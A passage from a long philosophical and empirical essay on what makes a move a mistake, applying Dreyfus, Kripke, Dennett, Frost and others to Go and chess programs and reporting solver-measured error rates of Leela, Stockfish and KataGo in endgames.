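Dreyfus's account helps explain how skilled action can be wrong even when no rule is being followed. If tension disappears when brain activity settles in the nearest valley, a lack of tension shows only that the response fits what the expert has learned. There may be a deeper valley, with a better response, that his experience never led him to. The alarm signal has the same weakness because it relies on a comparison with the past. An expert whose bad habit has never caused noticeable harm will get no warning.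 AlphaGo's value estimate had a similar weakness in its fourth game against Lee, when it dropped only after AlphaGo had already damaged its position.

If felt rightness were the standard, these experts could not have been wrong until they felt they were. In *Naturalism, non-factualism, and normative situated behaviour*, Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García (2018) draw on Wittgenstein to argue that a standard needs something outside the individual. They say that without training and correction by other people, someone could not be aware of the difference between following a rule and merely thinking he is following it. Rietveld likewise holds that reliable participation in a communal custom is what matters for following a rule, even "blindly".

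Custom works well as a standard for how far apart to stand in an elevator, where the right distance is roughly the one that people there find comfortable. It works less well in Go, where the rules determine who wins from a given position. The professionals who found move 37 strange shared a well-trained sense of what a good move looks like, but their agreement could not make the move bad. In tailoring, fashion may settle some questions, such as the width of a lapel, but a jacket that won't button is a failure whatever the tailor and his colleagues feel about it.

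Dreyfus's account has a related difficulty. He says that a neural network's designer defines success for it, while success for an agent in the world depends on some measure of satisfaction. If satisfaction meant only relief from tension, the feeling would be used to judge the same experiences that trained it. The tennis player avoids this circularity because the ball lands in or out, so his sense of a good swing has to agree with something he doesn't control.

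An expert's feeling that a move is right is therefore better understood as evidence that it is right. Suppose an expert makes 1,000 moves, including 50 mistakes, and feels discontent at 30 of the mistakes and 40 of the sound moves.

| | Felt right | Felt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound moves | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Mistakes | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Only about 2 percent of the moves that felt right to the player were mistakes, compared with 5 percent of all his moves, so the feeling was useful. But 20 mistakes did not feel wrong, and more than half of the moves that did feel wrong were sound, so an expert who always acted on this feeling would change many sound moves.

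The reliability of the feeling should depend on the feedback that shaped it. A tennis player sees where the ball went within a second or two, while a Go player may wait two hundred moves for a result that reflects all of them. We would therefore expect the tennis player's feel for a swing to be more reliable than the Go player's feel for an opening, even if both have practiced equally hard. This may partly explain why a generation of professional Go players had to reconsider moves they thought they knew were bad.

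### Deliberation in one-minute chess

Most contributors to the 2013 book accepted that Dreyfus had described expert experience more or less correctly, but Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, disagreed. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she drew on her own experience and on conversations with other dancers, who think about how to respond to the music and give themselves instructions such as "stretch-lift-whoosh". She also said that performances on autopilot lack spark. The reviewer adds evidence that highly experienced pilots appear to analyze a situation more than less experienced pilots do.

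Montero (2011), in *Intuitions without concepts lose the game*, acknowledges that Dreyfus, who uses chess as an example, accepts that chess players deliberate. But he thinks their deliberation depends on an intuitive perception of the position that is not itself rational. Montero argues that even this intuitive part of chess is "rational through and through".

Montero (2019), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, considers the hardest case, games in which each player has one minute for all their moves, or an average of 1.5 seconds per move in a 40-move game. She argues against both Dreyfus and McDowell that players still deliberate consciously in such games. Her evidence includes two small studies of chess players and the players' own reports. The reports call for some caution because the batsmen were so wrong about where they were looking, although people may find it easier to notice that they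 are thinking than to notice where they are looking.

In *Chess and the conscious mind*, Montero also says her results support earlier work by Yu-Hsuan Chang and David Lane. Their 2016 analysis of 100 speed chess games showed that players, especially stronger ones, often spend a large part of their time on a few moves. An average of a second or two per move can therefore be misleading, because a player who moves instantly in familiar positions saves time to calculate in difficult ones.

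Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to count the blunders of the same 23 grandmasters in hundreds of slow tournament games, rapid games, and rapid games played blindfold, without sight of the board. The grandmasters made more and larger blunders in rapid games than in slow ones. Within rapid games, playing blindfold made no clear difference.

This casts some doubt on Dreyfus's claim that excellent players can move every five to ten seconds, or even faster, "without any serious degradation in performance". Leela's results at piece odds also suggest that the claim is too optimistic, since Leela did much worse when its human opponents had longer to think.

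But neither comparison shows that players deliberate in one-minute games. Extra time presumably helps because players use it to calculate, and Dreyfus can accept that they calculate when they have the time. Rapid chess is also much slower than one-minute chess. The evidence from speed games is more relevant to Montero's claim, but it shows deliberation only on some moves.

The grandmaster's story about his arm doesn't settle the question either. He may have been exaggerating, or he may have planned the move during his opponent's turn or thought too quickly to notice. Even if some moves in a time scramble do come without thought, they may not be typical of expert chess.

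The same fast move could be a mistake on either Montero's or Dreyfus's account, and the two differ here mainly in how they explain what went wrong. On Montero's account, the player often miscalculates, for example by overlooking a reply, and may be able to say afterward what he overlooked. Dreyfus's account implies that the player typically fails to notice that the position is different from others like it, and he may never be able to put the difference into words.

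### When a failure is a mistake

Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García distinguish acting correctly from succeeding, and hold that a person can do either without the other. A poker player who calls a bet at terrible odds has made a mistake even if she wins, while one who calls at favorable odds and loses has had bad luck.

Incapacity is harder to separate from error. In a passage that Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo-García quote, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle points out that we don't call a clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a circus seal for performing its tricks flawlessly. "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them." By the same reasoning, a clock that runs slow has a fault but hasn't made a mistake. (Whether a learned game program is more like the clock or the player is a separate question.)

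In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle describes mistakes as exercises of competence. He gives the example that only someone who knows some Russian can misunderstand a Russian sentence, because a person who knows none can't take it to mean anything. Likewise, a chess player who misjudges a sacrifice is using his ability to judge sacrifices, but using it badly. A child who has just learned how the pieces move and loses a queen to a deep combination hasn't misjudged anything, because he can't yet judge such combinations.

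In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe gives a way to tell where a mistake lies. She imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his performance, and he can't fix it by changing the list. But if the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective has to correct what he wrote.

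A chess player who means to move his rook but picks up the bishop beside it has made a mistake in performance. If he moves the rook as intended but the plan is poor, the mistake is in his judgment of the position. A chess engine would mark both moves as errors, but the player would say he hadn't meant to play the first one.

Dreyfus's account of skilled coping can explain how an expert makes a mistake without a goal in mind. Anscombe's example seems to make this difficult, because the expert has no list that his performance could fail to match. But Dreyfus accepts, in the course of a different argument, that an action must bring the world into line with "what we would want if we thought about it". The grandmaster whose arm shoots out and leaves his queen undefended had no plan to compare the move with, but he would have wanted to keep the queen, and he knows it as soon as he looks at the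 board.

To count as a person's mistake, a movement also has to be his own. If an electrode in his brain moves his arm and he knocks over a piece, he is not acting, so he has not made a mistake. Dreyfus says that a person acting in flow remains in control in the sense that he could stop if he wanted to. In his reply to McDowell, Dreyfus gives this ability as the reason he takes responsibility for what he does while absorbed.

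Whether a failure counts against an expert therefore depends on what he can normally do. Fan Hui judged Lee by this standard when he said Lee would normally have avoided his retreat in game five. This is only Fan's opinion, but it is the right sort of evidence because it concerns Lee's ability as well as the position.

Perfect play is the same standard for every player, whatever their ability. Suppose a grandmaster reaches an endgame in which only one move wins, for reasons no human player has understood, and he chooses another. The tablebase shows that his move was a mistake, but it would be odd to say that his skill failed him, since he never had the skill to find the winning move.

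## Can a learned system make mistakes of its own?

It is hard to say whether a learned game program is more like Ryle's slow clock, which has a fault but makes no mistakes, or a grandmaster who misjudges a position. When the program gives up a winning position, everyone can agree that the move was bad. But "the program made a mistake" could be a fact about the program, or it could mean only that people had hoped for a better move.

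### Turing's two kinds of error

Alan Turing (1950) argued that the objection that machines cannot make mistakes confuses two kinds of error. An "error of functioning" occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design. An "error of conclusion" can arise only when the machine's output has a meaning. A machine that types "0 = 1" makes an error of conclusion because the equation is false, even if every circuit is working. Turing also mentions a machine that generalizes from cases it has observed. Even if its method is good, we must expect some of its conclusions to be false.

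An abstract machine is a mathematical description, not a physical object, so by definition it cannot make errors of functioning. Turing thinks this is the only sense in which machines never make mistakes. A trained Go network is close to an abstract machine. It consists of a list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with the board position. The procedure runs correctly unless the hardware fails. When AlphaGo's value network gave a figure of around 70 percent during its collapse against Lee Sedol, it made an error of conclusion, not of functioning.

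Even this verdict assumes that the figure represents a chance of winning. The policy in a typical Go program outputs 362 numbers, one for each point on the board and one for passing. They are move probabilities only because the program uses them that way. If someone sent the same numbers to a printer as shades of gray, none of them would be right or wrong.

Whether an output is a mistake also depends on what the machine is using it for. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by asking questions. Perfect arithmetic would give the machine away, so Turing expects a machine programmed for the game to insert wrong answers deliberately. These arithmetic errors are good play because they help the machine pass as a person.

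### Bad at Go or perfect at another game?

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the American philosopher Saul Kripke developed an argument that we cannot discover what a machine is doing just by studying its behavior, however closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out with an example from arithmetic. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and otherwise it is 5.

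The suggestion is absurd, but all her past answers fit it. The skeptic also grants that she remembers everything she has done and thought, so the problem isn't a gap in her knowledge. The challenge is to find a fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus. That fact must distinguish addition from every other function that fits her past answers and explain why she ought to answer 125.

We can construct a similar case in Go with a network that evaluates every group of stones correctly except for one kind. It always rates a large ring of stones around some of the opponent's as safe, even when the opponent can capture the ring. (Real Go programs have a messier version of this weakness, which attackers have used to beat them.) Now suppose a club plays "ring Go", a variant that forbids capturing such a ring. All the network's evaluations would be correct in ring Go. So is the network making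 mistakes at Go, or is it playing ring Go correctly?

We can't settle this from the network's past games if no rings have come up in them. We could then consider its dispositions, meaning what it would do in any position we might give it. Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. This objection has little force here, because a Go board allows only finitely many positions and the network has a definite output for each.

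Kripke's point about systematic errors is much more damaging. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes someone who is disposed to answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We want to say that she is adding incorrectly, but if her dispositions determine which function she means, she must mean a different function and be computing it correctly. Similarly, the network's dispositions include its evaluations of rings, so they fit ring Go exactly and Go only approximately, and if they alone determine what the network is doing, it can never make a mistake.

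Counting only the ring network's dispositions under ideal conditions does not establish that it made a mistake. Nothing in the network has broken, so repairing it would not change its evaluations. If "ideal" means conditions in which it evaluates rings correctly by the rules of Go, we have already assumed that the network is supposed to be playing Go.

Kripke applied the argument to machines in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains from a transcript. He argued that a physical object malfunctions only "if considered as an implementation of" a particular program. A calculator that prints 0 when given two enormous numbers has failed if it is supposed to multiply them, but has worked correctly if it is supposed to "nultiply" them, which means giving the product for smaller numbers and 0 for larger ones. We can use physics to explain what happens inside the calculator,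 but not to determine which program to judge it against.

Some philosophers think dispositions can do more to fix meaning than Kripke allows. *Meaning, mistake and miscalculation* adapts Simon Blackburn's suggestion that a person's "extended" dispositions fix what a word applies to, and argues that systematic mistakes are not a coherent possibility for many ordinary words. One way to extend someone's dispositions is to include how she would respond after checking her work. The person who says that 6 + 5 is 10 may take it back after counting on her fingers. Similarly, when a longer search overturns the first choice of a Go program's policy, that choice is wrong by the program's own later calculation. This doesn't help if the search never reaches the capture of the ring, because the program will then never revise its evaluation.

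*Kripke on functionalism and automata* replies that the usual definition of physical computation avoids the circularity Kripke alleged. But if we identified the function from the machine's physical workings, we would presumably conclude that the ring network computes the ring Go evaluation, and we still would not know whether it had failed.

Perhaps Go is the more natural thing to compute. Burgess describes a reply, drawn from the philosopher David Lewis and his followers, on which reality contains natural divisions, like the planes along which a crystal splits, and our practice picks out the nearest one. Burgess can respond only with an "incredulous stare". The reply would also favor Go less clearly than it favors addition, because 57 is an arbitrary place for a rule to change, while forming a ring is a real geometric property of stones.

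Kripke's argument casts doubt on whether the network's own behavior can make Go, rather than ring Go, the standard that applies to it. Whether a particular move loses a game of Go still follows from the rules.

### What people built it to do

Nobody has this doubt about an ordinary calculator because, as Burgess says, we take for granted the intentions of the people who designed it. The developers of a Go program want it to play Go, so the ring network makes a mistake when it rates a doomed ring as safe. If the ring Go club had built an identical network for its own game, the same output would be correct.

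On this view, saying that a program "made a mistake" does more than express disappointment, because the developers had their aim before the game started and anyone can check what it was. The mistake is still a fact about the program's relation to people, much as a bicycle's being stolen is a fact about its relation to its owner. It can be true that the program made a mistake even though we couldn't discover this by examining the weights.

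Designers' intentions are a less useful standard for judging mistakes in the parts of a program than in the whole. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win, but first trained its policy to predict human moves. An evaluator who calls the policy's low probability for move 37 a mistake has to say whether the policy was supposed to predict people or to find good moves. Intentions can also be vague. Developers who want a program to "play well" may never have decided whether it should give up points to make a win safer.

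### What training selected

A learned system's training may provide a more precise standard. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) builds on the idea that a history of learning or selection can give a thing standards of success. Ruth Millikan developed one version of this idea in 1984 to explain how thoughts can be true or false. On her approach, a part's function is whatever explains why parts of that kind still exist. Hearts still exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that doesn't pump blood is failing.

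Burgess rejects this kind of argument for hearts. He thinks we can learn from evolution what a heart does but not what it is for, because nobody designed it. The objection is weaker for a Go network, since people set up the selection process and chose what it would reward.

Suppose the ring network learned by playing Go against itself. Training preserved its way of evaluating groups because it played better when its evaluations matched which groups could be captured. Adding "except for rings" would not improve that explanation. The network's function is therefore to evaluate groups as Go requires, and it fails at this when it misjudges a ring.

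But suppose no ring ever appeared in training. A network trained on ring Go could then have played the same games and received the same rewards, because the one rule that differs would never have come into use. Millikan's approach could still appeal to the rules that determined who won, but nothing that happened in training would distinguish the two games. The case for a mistake is stronger if the network lost some training games because of rings and training had begun, however weakly, to correct the fault.

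Butlin also distinguishes having a function from having a goal. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples labelled with the correct outputs. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Its answer for one picture does not affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, and its outputs affect the situations it will face. It can learn to do something that brings no immediate reward because it leads to a better situation later. Butlin argues that such a system pursues goals and is an agent in a minimal sense, whereas AlexNet, like a heart, only has a function.

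An evaluator can therefore describe the two systems' mistakes slightly differently. When AlexNet labels a panda as a bear, it fails to perform its function. When a Go program trained by self-play sacrifices stones for an attack that doesn't work, it has chosen a poor means to its goal of winning. Both descriptions apply to AlphaGo, because it contained a network that learned to copy people and then improved through self-play.

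Training rewards what works, even when it is inaccurate. In *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, Frost (2012) raises this objection to attempts to explain mistaken beliefs as failures of function. A false belief can be more useful than a true one, and an animal might save time and effort by representing its food inaccurately. Similarly, if rings are rare, a network that ignores them may have more capacity left for common positions and win more games overall. Leela's odds-playing network is a clearer example. Its developers trained it to expect human errors, so it may rate a theoretically lost position as favorable. That estimate is false under perfect play, but its training rewarded such estimates.

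Frost also points out that a function can be performed more or less well, while a belief either is or isn't mistaken. A heart can pump at 80 percent of its normal output, and someone has to decide how low the output must fall to count as a failure. This is less of a problem for a Go move, because the perfect-play value shows whether the move keeps a win or loses it. It is more of a problem for a value estimate. If a network gives a 60 percent chance of winning in a position that is a win, we can't tell from its training whether the estimate is wrong or just cautious.

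### The best overall interpretation

People who work with game programs usually say that a program misjudged something without first consulting a theory of functions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought such descriptions could be literally correct. In his view, a system has a belief or an aim if attributing it is part of the best way to predict and explain what the system does. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalls a designer of chess programs complaining that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description captured how the program played, although this wasn't stated anywhere in its code.

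Similarly, we could say that the ring network is trying to win at Go and wrongly believes that rings are safe. This predicts that it will ignore an attack on a ring until it's too late. Saying that it is playing ring Go predicts the same moves but would make its behavior harder to understand, because the people around it are playing Go and its results make sense as those of a strong Go player with one blind spot.

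The best interpretation can change with the setting, as Dennett shows with a vending machine in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Its builders made it to accept American quarters, but it also accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is an error. If the owners move the machine to Panama to collect the local coins, it should accept them, even though nothing inside it has changed. Likewise, if someone uses the club's ring Go network to play Go, we can come to treat its evaluations of rings as mistakes.

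Critics worry that this puts the mistake entirely in the interpreter's mind. *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality* (Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2015) calls this danger a collapse into "mere ascriptivism". The danger is limited because an interpretation has to predict what the system will do. An opponent who thinks the network overrates rings can beat it, while one who thinks it overrates corner groups will lose. But more than one interpretation can sometimes fit the predictions, and whether we interpret the network as playing Go or ring Go depends on its surroundings.

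Dennett's view suits an evaluator who is willing to revise a verdict. On this view, "the program misjudged the ring" is the best account so far, and a better one could replace it. This happened with move 37, which people first saw as a slip and later as part of a plan.

### Capacities that can misfire

Frost thinks error is more than a matter of interpretation. He argues that some capacities are fallible, which means that a mistake is also an exercise of the capacity, though an imperfect one. On most theories, by contrast, a capacity is either exercised successfully or not exercised at all.

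Frost's example is a baseball player who catches an easy ball and then fumbles an identical one. She keeps her ability throughout and uses it on the second attempt, but she drops her glove hand while checking third base and can't raise it again in time. Frost calls this a mistake. If someone had pushed her, it would have been interference, and if someone had kept her away from the ball, prevention.

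The distinction applies well to game programs. A memory fault that corrupts a calculation is interference, much like Turing's error of functioning. A power cut before the program can move is prevention. An evaluation that goes wrong while everything runs normally looks like the fumbled catch.

Unlike the catcher, who usually catches such balls, the ring network always gets doomed rings wrong. It may have no ability to evaluate them that it could exercise badly, like the child who loses his queen to a combination he could not have understood. But Frost says that we shouldn't invent a separate capacity for every group of cases. A hot knife doesn't have one capacity to heat butter and another to heat bread. If the network uses the same machinery for rings as for every other group, it is more natural to say it has one capacity, for evaluating groups, which it exercises badly on rings.

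Frost expects every mistake to have an explanation like the dropped glove hand. Suppose researchers found that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone, and that in a ring the information travels all the way around, so the network counts the same liberties twice. This would explain how the network makes a mistake in Go, and it would explain equally well how the network arrives at correct evaluations for ring Go.

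Frost compares a fallible capacity to know with a capacity "to know or merely believe". Both produce the same mixture of knowledge and error, but only the first is directed toward knowledge, so that falling short of it counts as failure. Frost holds that this direction belongs to the nature of the capacity and can't be reduced to anything non-normative. If he is right, we can't tell from a network's outputs whether it has a fallible capacity to evaluate groups or merely a capacity to produce some true and some false evaluations.

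Frost would probably hesitate to say that a network makes mistakes, because he starts from the observation that things without minds, such as rocks and pistons, don't make them. An evaluator who adopts his account can explain why the ring error is more like a player's mistake than a breakdown, but can't call it a mistake without first deciding that the network has the right kind of capacity.

### Standards that the system holds itself to

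The standards discussed so far come from designers, training, interpreters or the nature of a capacity. John Haugeland, an American philosopher and former student of Dreyfus, thought more was needed. He wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In *Truth and Rule-Following*, an essay in his 1998 collection *Having Thought*, he used chess to explain what he thought was missing. Chess players make legal moves, but they also watch for violations and insist that everyone, themselves included, keep to the rules. In his view, someone who let an opponent's rook move diagonally and carried on would not really be playing chess.

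By this test, the ring network makes no mistakes of its own. The code that blocks illegal moves in a Go program enforces the developers' commitment to the rules. If they changed it to enforce the rules of ring Go, nothing in the program would resist the change. The move still loses the game, and the developers may have been wrong to trust the network, but the network hasn't fallen short of any standard it holds itself to. Dreyfus's emphasis on a player's emotional involvement suggests that he shared much of this outlook.

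Kiverstein and Rietveld describe a less demanding way to be sensitive to a standard. A girl who has learned to ride a bicycle doesn't think about each movement, but she senses at once when she is losing her balance and corrects it. Animals too can appreciate whether they have an adequate grip on their surroundings, although questions of truth matter only in human life. A game program's search is somewhat similar, since it shifts away from a move when the results get worse. But Kiverstein and Rietveld connect this sensitivity in animals with their needs and concerns, starting with the need to stay alive. A Go program has no comparable stake in a game, since it runs just as well after a loss.

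Someone may not have to care about a standard to fall short of it. A bored clerk who doesn't care whether his sums are right can still get them wrong. Haugeland could reply that the clerk learned arithmetic as a practice with standards, and would have to admit the error if someone pointed it out. This is a good reply about the clerk, but it shows only that he can be held accountable for his sums, and the total was wrong before anyone asked him about it.

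The accounts differ most clearly on identical networks with different histories. The three networks in the table have the same weights, and in a game of Go they all rate the same doomed ring of stones as safe.

| Where the standard comes from | Developers trained it for Go | A club trained it for ring Go, and someone enters it in a Go tournament | Its weights came together by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
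| Designers' purpose | Mistake | No mistake by the network, though entering it was unwise | No standard applies |
| Training history | Mistake, most clearly if rings cost it training games | No mistake | No standard applies |
| Best interpretation | Mistake | Mistake, once people use it to play Go | Mistake, once people use it to play Go |
| A fallible capacity | Depends on whether it has one | Depends on whether it has one | Depends on whether it has one |
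| The system's own commitment | Not its own mistake | Not its own mistake | Not its own mistake |

In practice, an evaluator nearly always deals with the first network. Its designers' purpose, its training and the best interpretation of its play all imply the same standard, so it is reasonable to say that it made a mistake. The person saying so should still be able to name the standard, because the three can imply different standards, as they do for AlphaGo's policy and Leela's estimates.

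### Patterns that people can't see

An evaluator can also choose the right standard but conclude too quickly that a system has failed it. The philosopher Cameron Buckner raised this possibility about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. For example, a few invisible changes to a photograph of a panda can lead a network to label it a gibbon. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), Buckner asks whether a network that makes this apparent mistake may be detecting something real.

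He discusses experiments that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They altered pictures of one kind of thing, such as dogs, until a network classified them as another, such as cats. They then labeled the pictures as cats and used them to train a new network. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network did far better than chance at classifying unaltered pictures. The invisible changes must therefore have contained information that helps to distinguish cats from dogs.

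Buckner leaves open whether the patterns are features of the world that human senses miss or artifacts of the way networks process images. He compares artifacts to the flare that a bright light leaves in a photograph. The flare isn't an object in the scene, but someone who knows how it arises can use it to work out where the light came from. To decide whether to trust a pattern, we therefore need to understand where it comes from as well as how often it leads to correct predictions.

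The ring network may also be responding to a real pattern. Large groups with many liberties are usually safe in Go, so a network that relies on this will be right most of the time. But if the opponent can capture this particular ring, the evaluation is still wrong, even though the pattern would explain the mistake.

We can say this in Go because the rules determine whether the capture works. Move 37 also went against what people could see, but later analysis supported the idea behind it. With pictures, it's less clear what could show that human opinion is wrong. If the label "panda" means what people would call a panda, the network is wrong about the altered photograph, whatever it has detected. But if a label is meant to record a fact that people can get wrong, such as whether a scan shows a tumor, an answer that looks absurd could be correct.

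### Erring, knowing it and minding it

A chess player can blunder without finding out, or notice a blunder in a casual game and not care. Making a mistake, knowing about it and caring about it are separate even in people, and evidence that a machine does one of these isn't evidence that it does the others.

Reinforcement learning includes a signal that might seem to show a system recognizing its errors. Butlin explains it using Q-learning, the method behind a program that learned to play Atari games at a human level. The program estimates the total future reward from taking an action a in a situation s, which is written Q(s, a). After acting, it calculates the "temporal difference error":

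R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose γ is 1, there is no immediate reward, and the program's estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The result is −0.3, so it lowers its earlier estimate.

The signal measures the difference between two of the program's estimates, not whether a move was a mistake. If a program trained in this way overrates a ring at 0.9 both before and after a losing move, the signal is 0 even though the program has made a mistake. The signal can turn negative only when the program's estimate falls or the loss arrives. Many programs also stop learning before they play in public, so they no longer use such a signal to correct themselves.

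A sudden fall in the value estimate during play, like AlphaGo's at move 87 of its fourth game against Lee, has a similar limitation. It shows only that the program now rates the position lower. The estimate can fall because the program has just made a bad move, because its earlier estimate was too high, or because its new one is too low. To identify move 79 as a mistake, AlphaGo would have had to trace the fall to that move and identify a better alternative.

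A learned system can make a mistake without minding it. Turing described a simple learning machine that became less likely to repeat whatever came just before a "punishment" signal, and he added that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine." Similarly, a training penalty can change what a Go network does next time without the loss mattering to the network, and the move that earned the penalty was just as bad whether or not the loss mattered.

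## How often do strong learned systems err where perfect play is known?

Anyone with an exact solver can count how many of a learned program's moves throw away a win or a draw. Researchers have done this for several programs since 2021. The error rates they found range from one mistake in about 29,000 positions to more than one in two, depending on the program, the positions and what they counted as a mistake.

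### What exact solvers cover

An endgame tablebase works backward from checkmate, so it has to include every position with the pieces it covers. There are about 125 million positions with four pieces, 424 trillion with seven and 38 quadrillion with eight. A game of chess starts with 32 pieces. A compact set of seven-piece tables from 2018 takes up 18.4 terabytes, while an older set that records the distance to checkmate takes up 140.

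In February 2026 the chess site Lichess added a partial eight-piece table. Lichess' *Op1* gives its size as 63 tebibytes. According to *Tablebase revelations* (2026), the table covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn stand opposite each other in the same column. These make up just over 1 percent of all eight-piece positions, but perhaps half of those that occur in real games.

Go has no endgame tablebases, because the board fills up during play. Exact solvers exist only for small boards and specially structured endgames. For example, *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) describes a faster solver for a variant of Go on a 7×7 board.

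In the 1990s, Martin Müller, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, developed a solver for endgames on larger boards. It first identifies stones that nobody can capture and the territory they surround, which leaves several small areas that don't affect one another. It then searches each area separately. The search must allow a player to move twice in a row in an area, since the opponent may play elsewhere in between.

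Finally, the solver compares moves by their incentive, or how much each improves the position. If one move's incentive is at least as good as all the others, the solver plays it without searching further. If not, it looks ahead to compare the best candidates. It can solve puzzles with more than 60 moves left, but only if it can prove that the walls between the areas are safe. Müller had to redraw published problems to make this possible.

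A small example shows what incentive adds. Suppose White is to move, and Black can still score in a corridor and at some single points. Black gets 2 points by closing the corridor. If White enters it first, only 1 point remains, and Black gets it only by playing there before White does. Each single point is worth 1 to Black if Black plays there first and nothing if White does.

| What is left | Black's points if White starts in the corridor | Black's points if White starts at a single point |
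|---|---|---|
| The corridor and one single point | 1 | 2 |
| The corridor and two single points | 2 | 2 |

The corridor move has the better incentive in both rows, because starting there is never worse, whatever else is on the board, but White gains nothing from it in the second row.

### Leela and Stockfish in chess endgames

In the largest test, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022, *On the Road to Perfection?*) gave Leela Chess Zero more than 20 million positions from nine kinds of endgame with three or four pieces. They kept only positions in which the choice of move could affect the result. They used the strict definition of a mistake, so Leela did not have to find the quickest win.

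Without search, a strong network from May 2021 made mistakes in 47,581 of 20.6 million four-piece positions, or 0.23 percent. A search of 400 visits reduced the number of mistakes to 714, or about one in 29,000 positions. The network made no mistakes in three-piece positions with the same search. A network from very early in training made mistakes in 10 percent of the four-piece positions without search and 0.8 percent with it.

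The remaining mistakes were concentrated in certain kinds of positions. With 400 visits, Leela erred only where the win, or the opponent's win after a wrong move, took many moves. Without search, it erred more often in positions whose distance from checkmate was uncommon, perhaps because its training had included fewer examples of them. In queen against rook, its error rate was 0.25 percent overall but 2 percent in the few positions that were draws.

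Sadmine and colleagues extended the test in 2023 to Stockfish, another leading chess engine, and to a 1 percent sample of some five-piece endgames. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32 percent of won positions and 1.07 percent of drawn ones. Stockfish's rates were 1.47 percent and 1.67 percent.

These figures depend on the engines' versions and settings. In queen against rook, Leela's error rate was about 1 percent, four times the rate that Haque and colleagues had found. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850 and used a somewhat different set of positions, so the higher rate doesn't show that Leela had become worse. Comparing the two engines this way is also a little unfair to Stockfish, which has a small, fast network and relies on search for much of its strength. In the four groups of positions that the researchers retested, both engines made far fewer mistakes when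 they could search 400 positions, though Leela still made fewer than Stockfish.

Some of Stockfish's mistakes would surprise a human player. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, it made mistakes in only 2,388 of about 932,000 won positions. The pawn was under attack in 87 percent of those mistakes, compared with 58 percent of its correct moves. Sadmine and colleagues note that people usually don't miss the chance to capture the last pawn in such endgames.

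### KataGo in Go endgames

KataGo did much worse on a set of Go problems in which half a point decides the game. The problems come from a 1994 book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, recounts that Berlekamp once set up a plausible endgame, beat a Japanese champion from it, then swapped sides and beat him again.

In *Analysing KataGo*, presented in 2024, Husna and Müller (2025) tested one of KataGo's strongest networks of late 2022 on four sets of positions. The first set contains Berlekamp and Wolfe's 22 problems, and the second contains Müller's redrawn versions. The third, called "perfect games", follows the solver's best play from nine of the redrawn problems. The fourth comes from simplified versions of one very large problem. The percentages are averages over five runs.

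| Test set | Positions | Correct without search | Correct with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Redrawn problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified large problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Much of the difference between the sets comes from the number of correct answers. Most of the original and redrawn problems have only one or two winning moves, while positions in the other sets often have between four and ten. The later positions in a perfect game also have fewer points left to fight over. KataGo's 73.6 percent success rate therefore applies to unusually difficult puzzles and doesn't imply that it gets a quarter of ordinary endgame moves wrong.

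Even a low error rate per move can lose a fair number of games. When KataGo played against the solver from winning positions in the perfect-games set, it kept the win in 109 of 120 games, or 90.8 percent. (The paper reports that KataGo used 500 visits per move in these games, while Husna gives 100.) If a player chose correctly 98.3 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent, its chance of keeping the win would fall to about 91 percent after only five or six moves in a row where it had to find a winning move.

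Husna and Müller found that KataGo was especially prone to mistakes in positions with several long corridors of similar value. It often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. In a typical game this would lose at most a point or so, but in these positions it was enough to lose the game.

### When more search makes the move worse

In both chess and Go, a longer search usually finds better moves. But Haque and colleagues describe a chess position in which Leela's policy ranked the correct move first and the search selected a wrong one. The policy gave a probability of 35.6 percent to the pawn move d4, which wins, and 34.8 percent to the king move Kb3, which only draws. The network's value estimate was higher for Kb3 (0.146) than for d4 (0.105), on a scale from −1 to 1.

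Leela's search combines these numbers as AlphaGo's does. The two probabilities were almost equal, so the value estimates decided where most of the early visits went, and Leela chose Kb3 in searches of up to 1,600 visits. At about 2,200 visits the search was deep enough to confirm the win after d4, and from 2,700 visits on Leela played d4. In another position, where both the policy and the early search were wrong, Leela needed about 12,000 visits to find a winning move.

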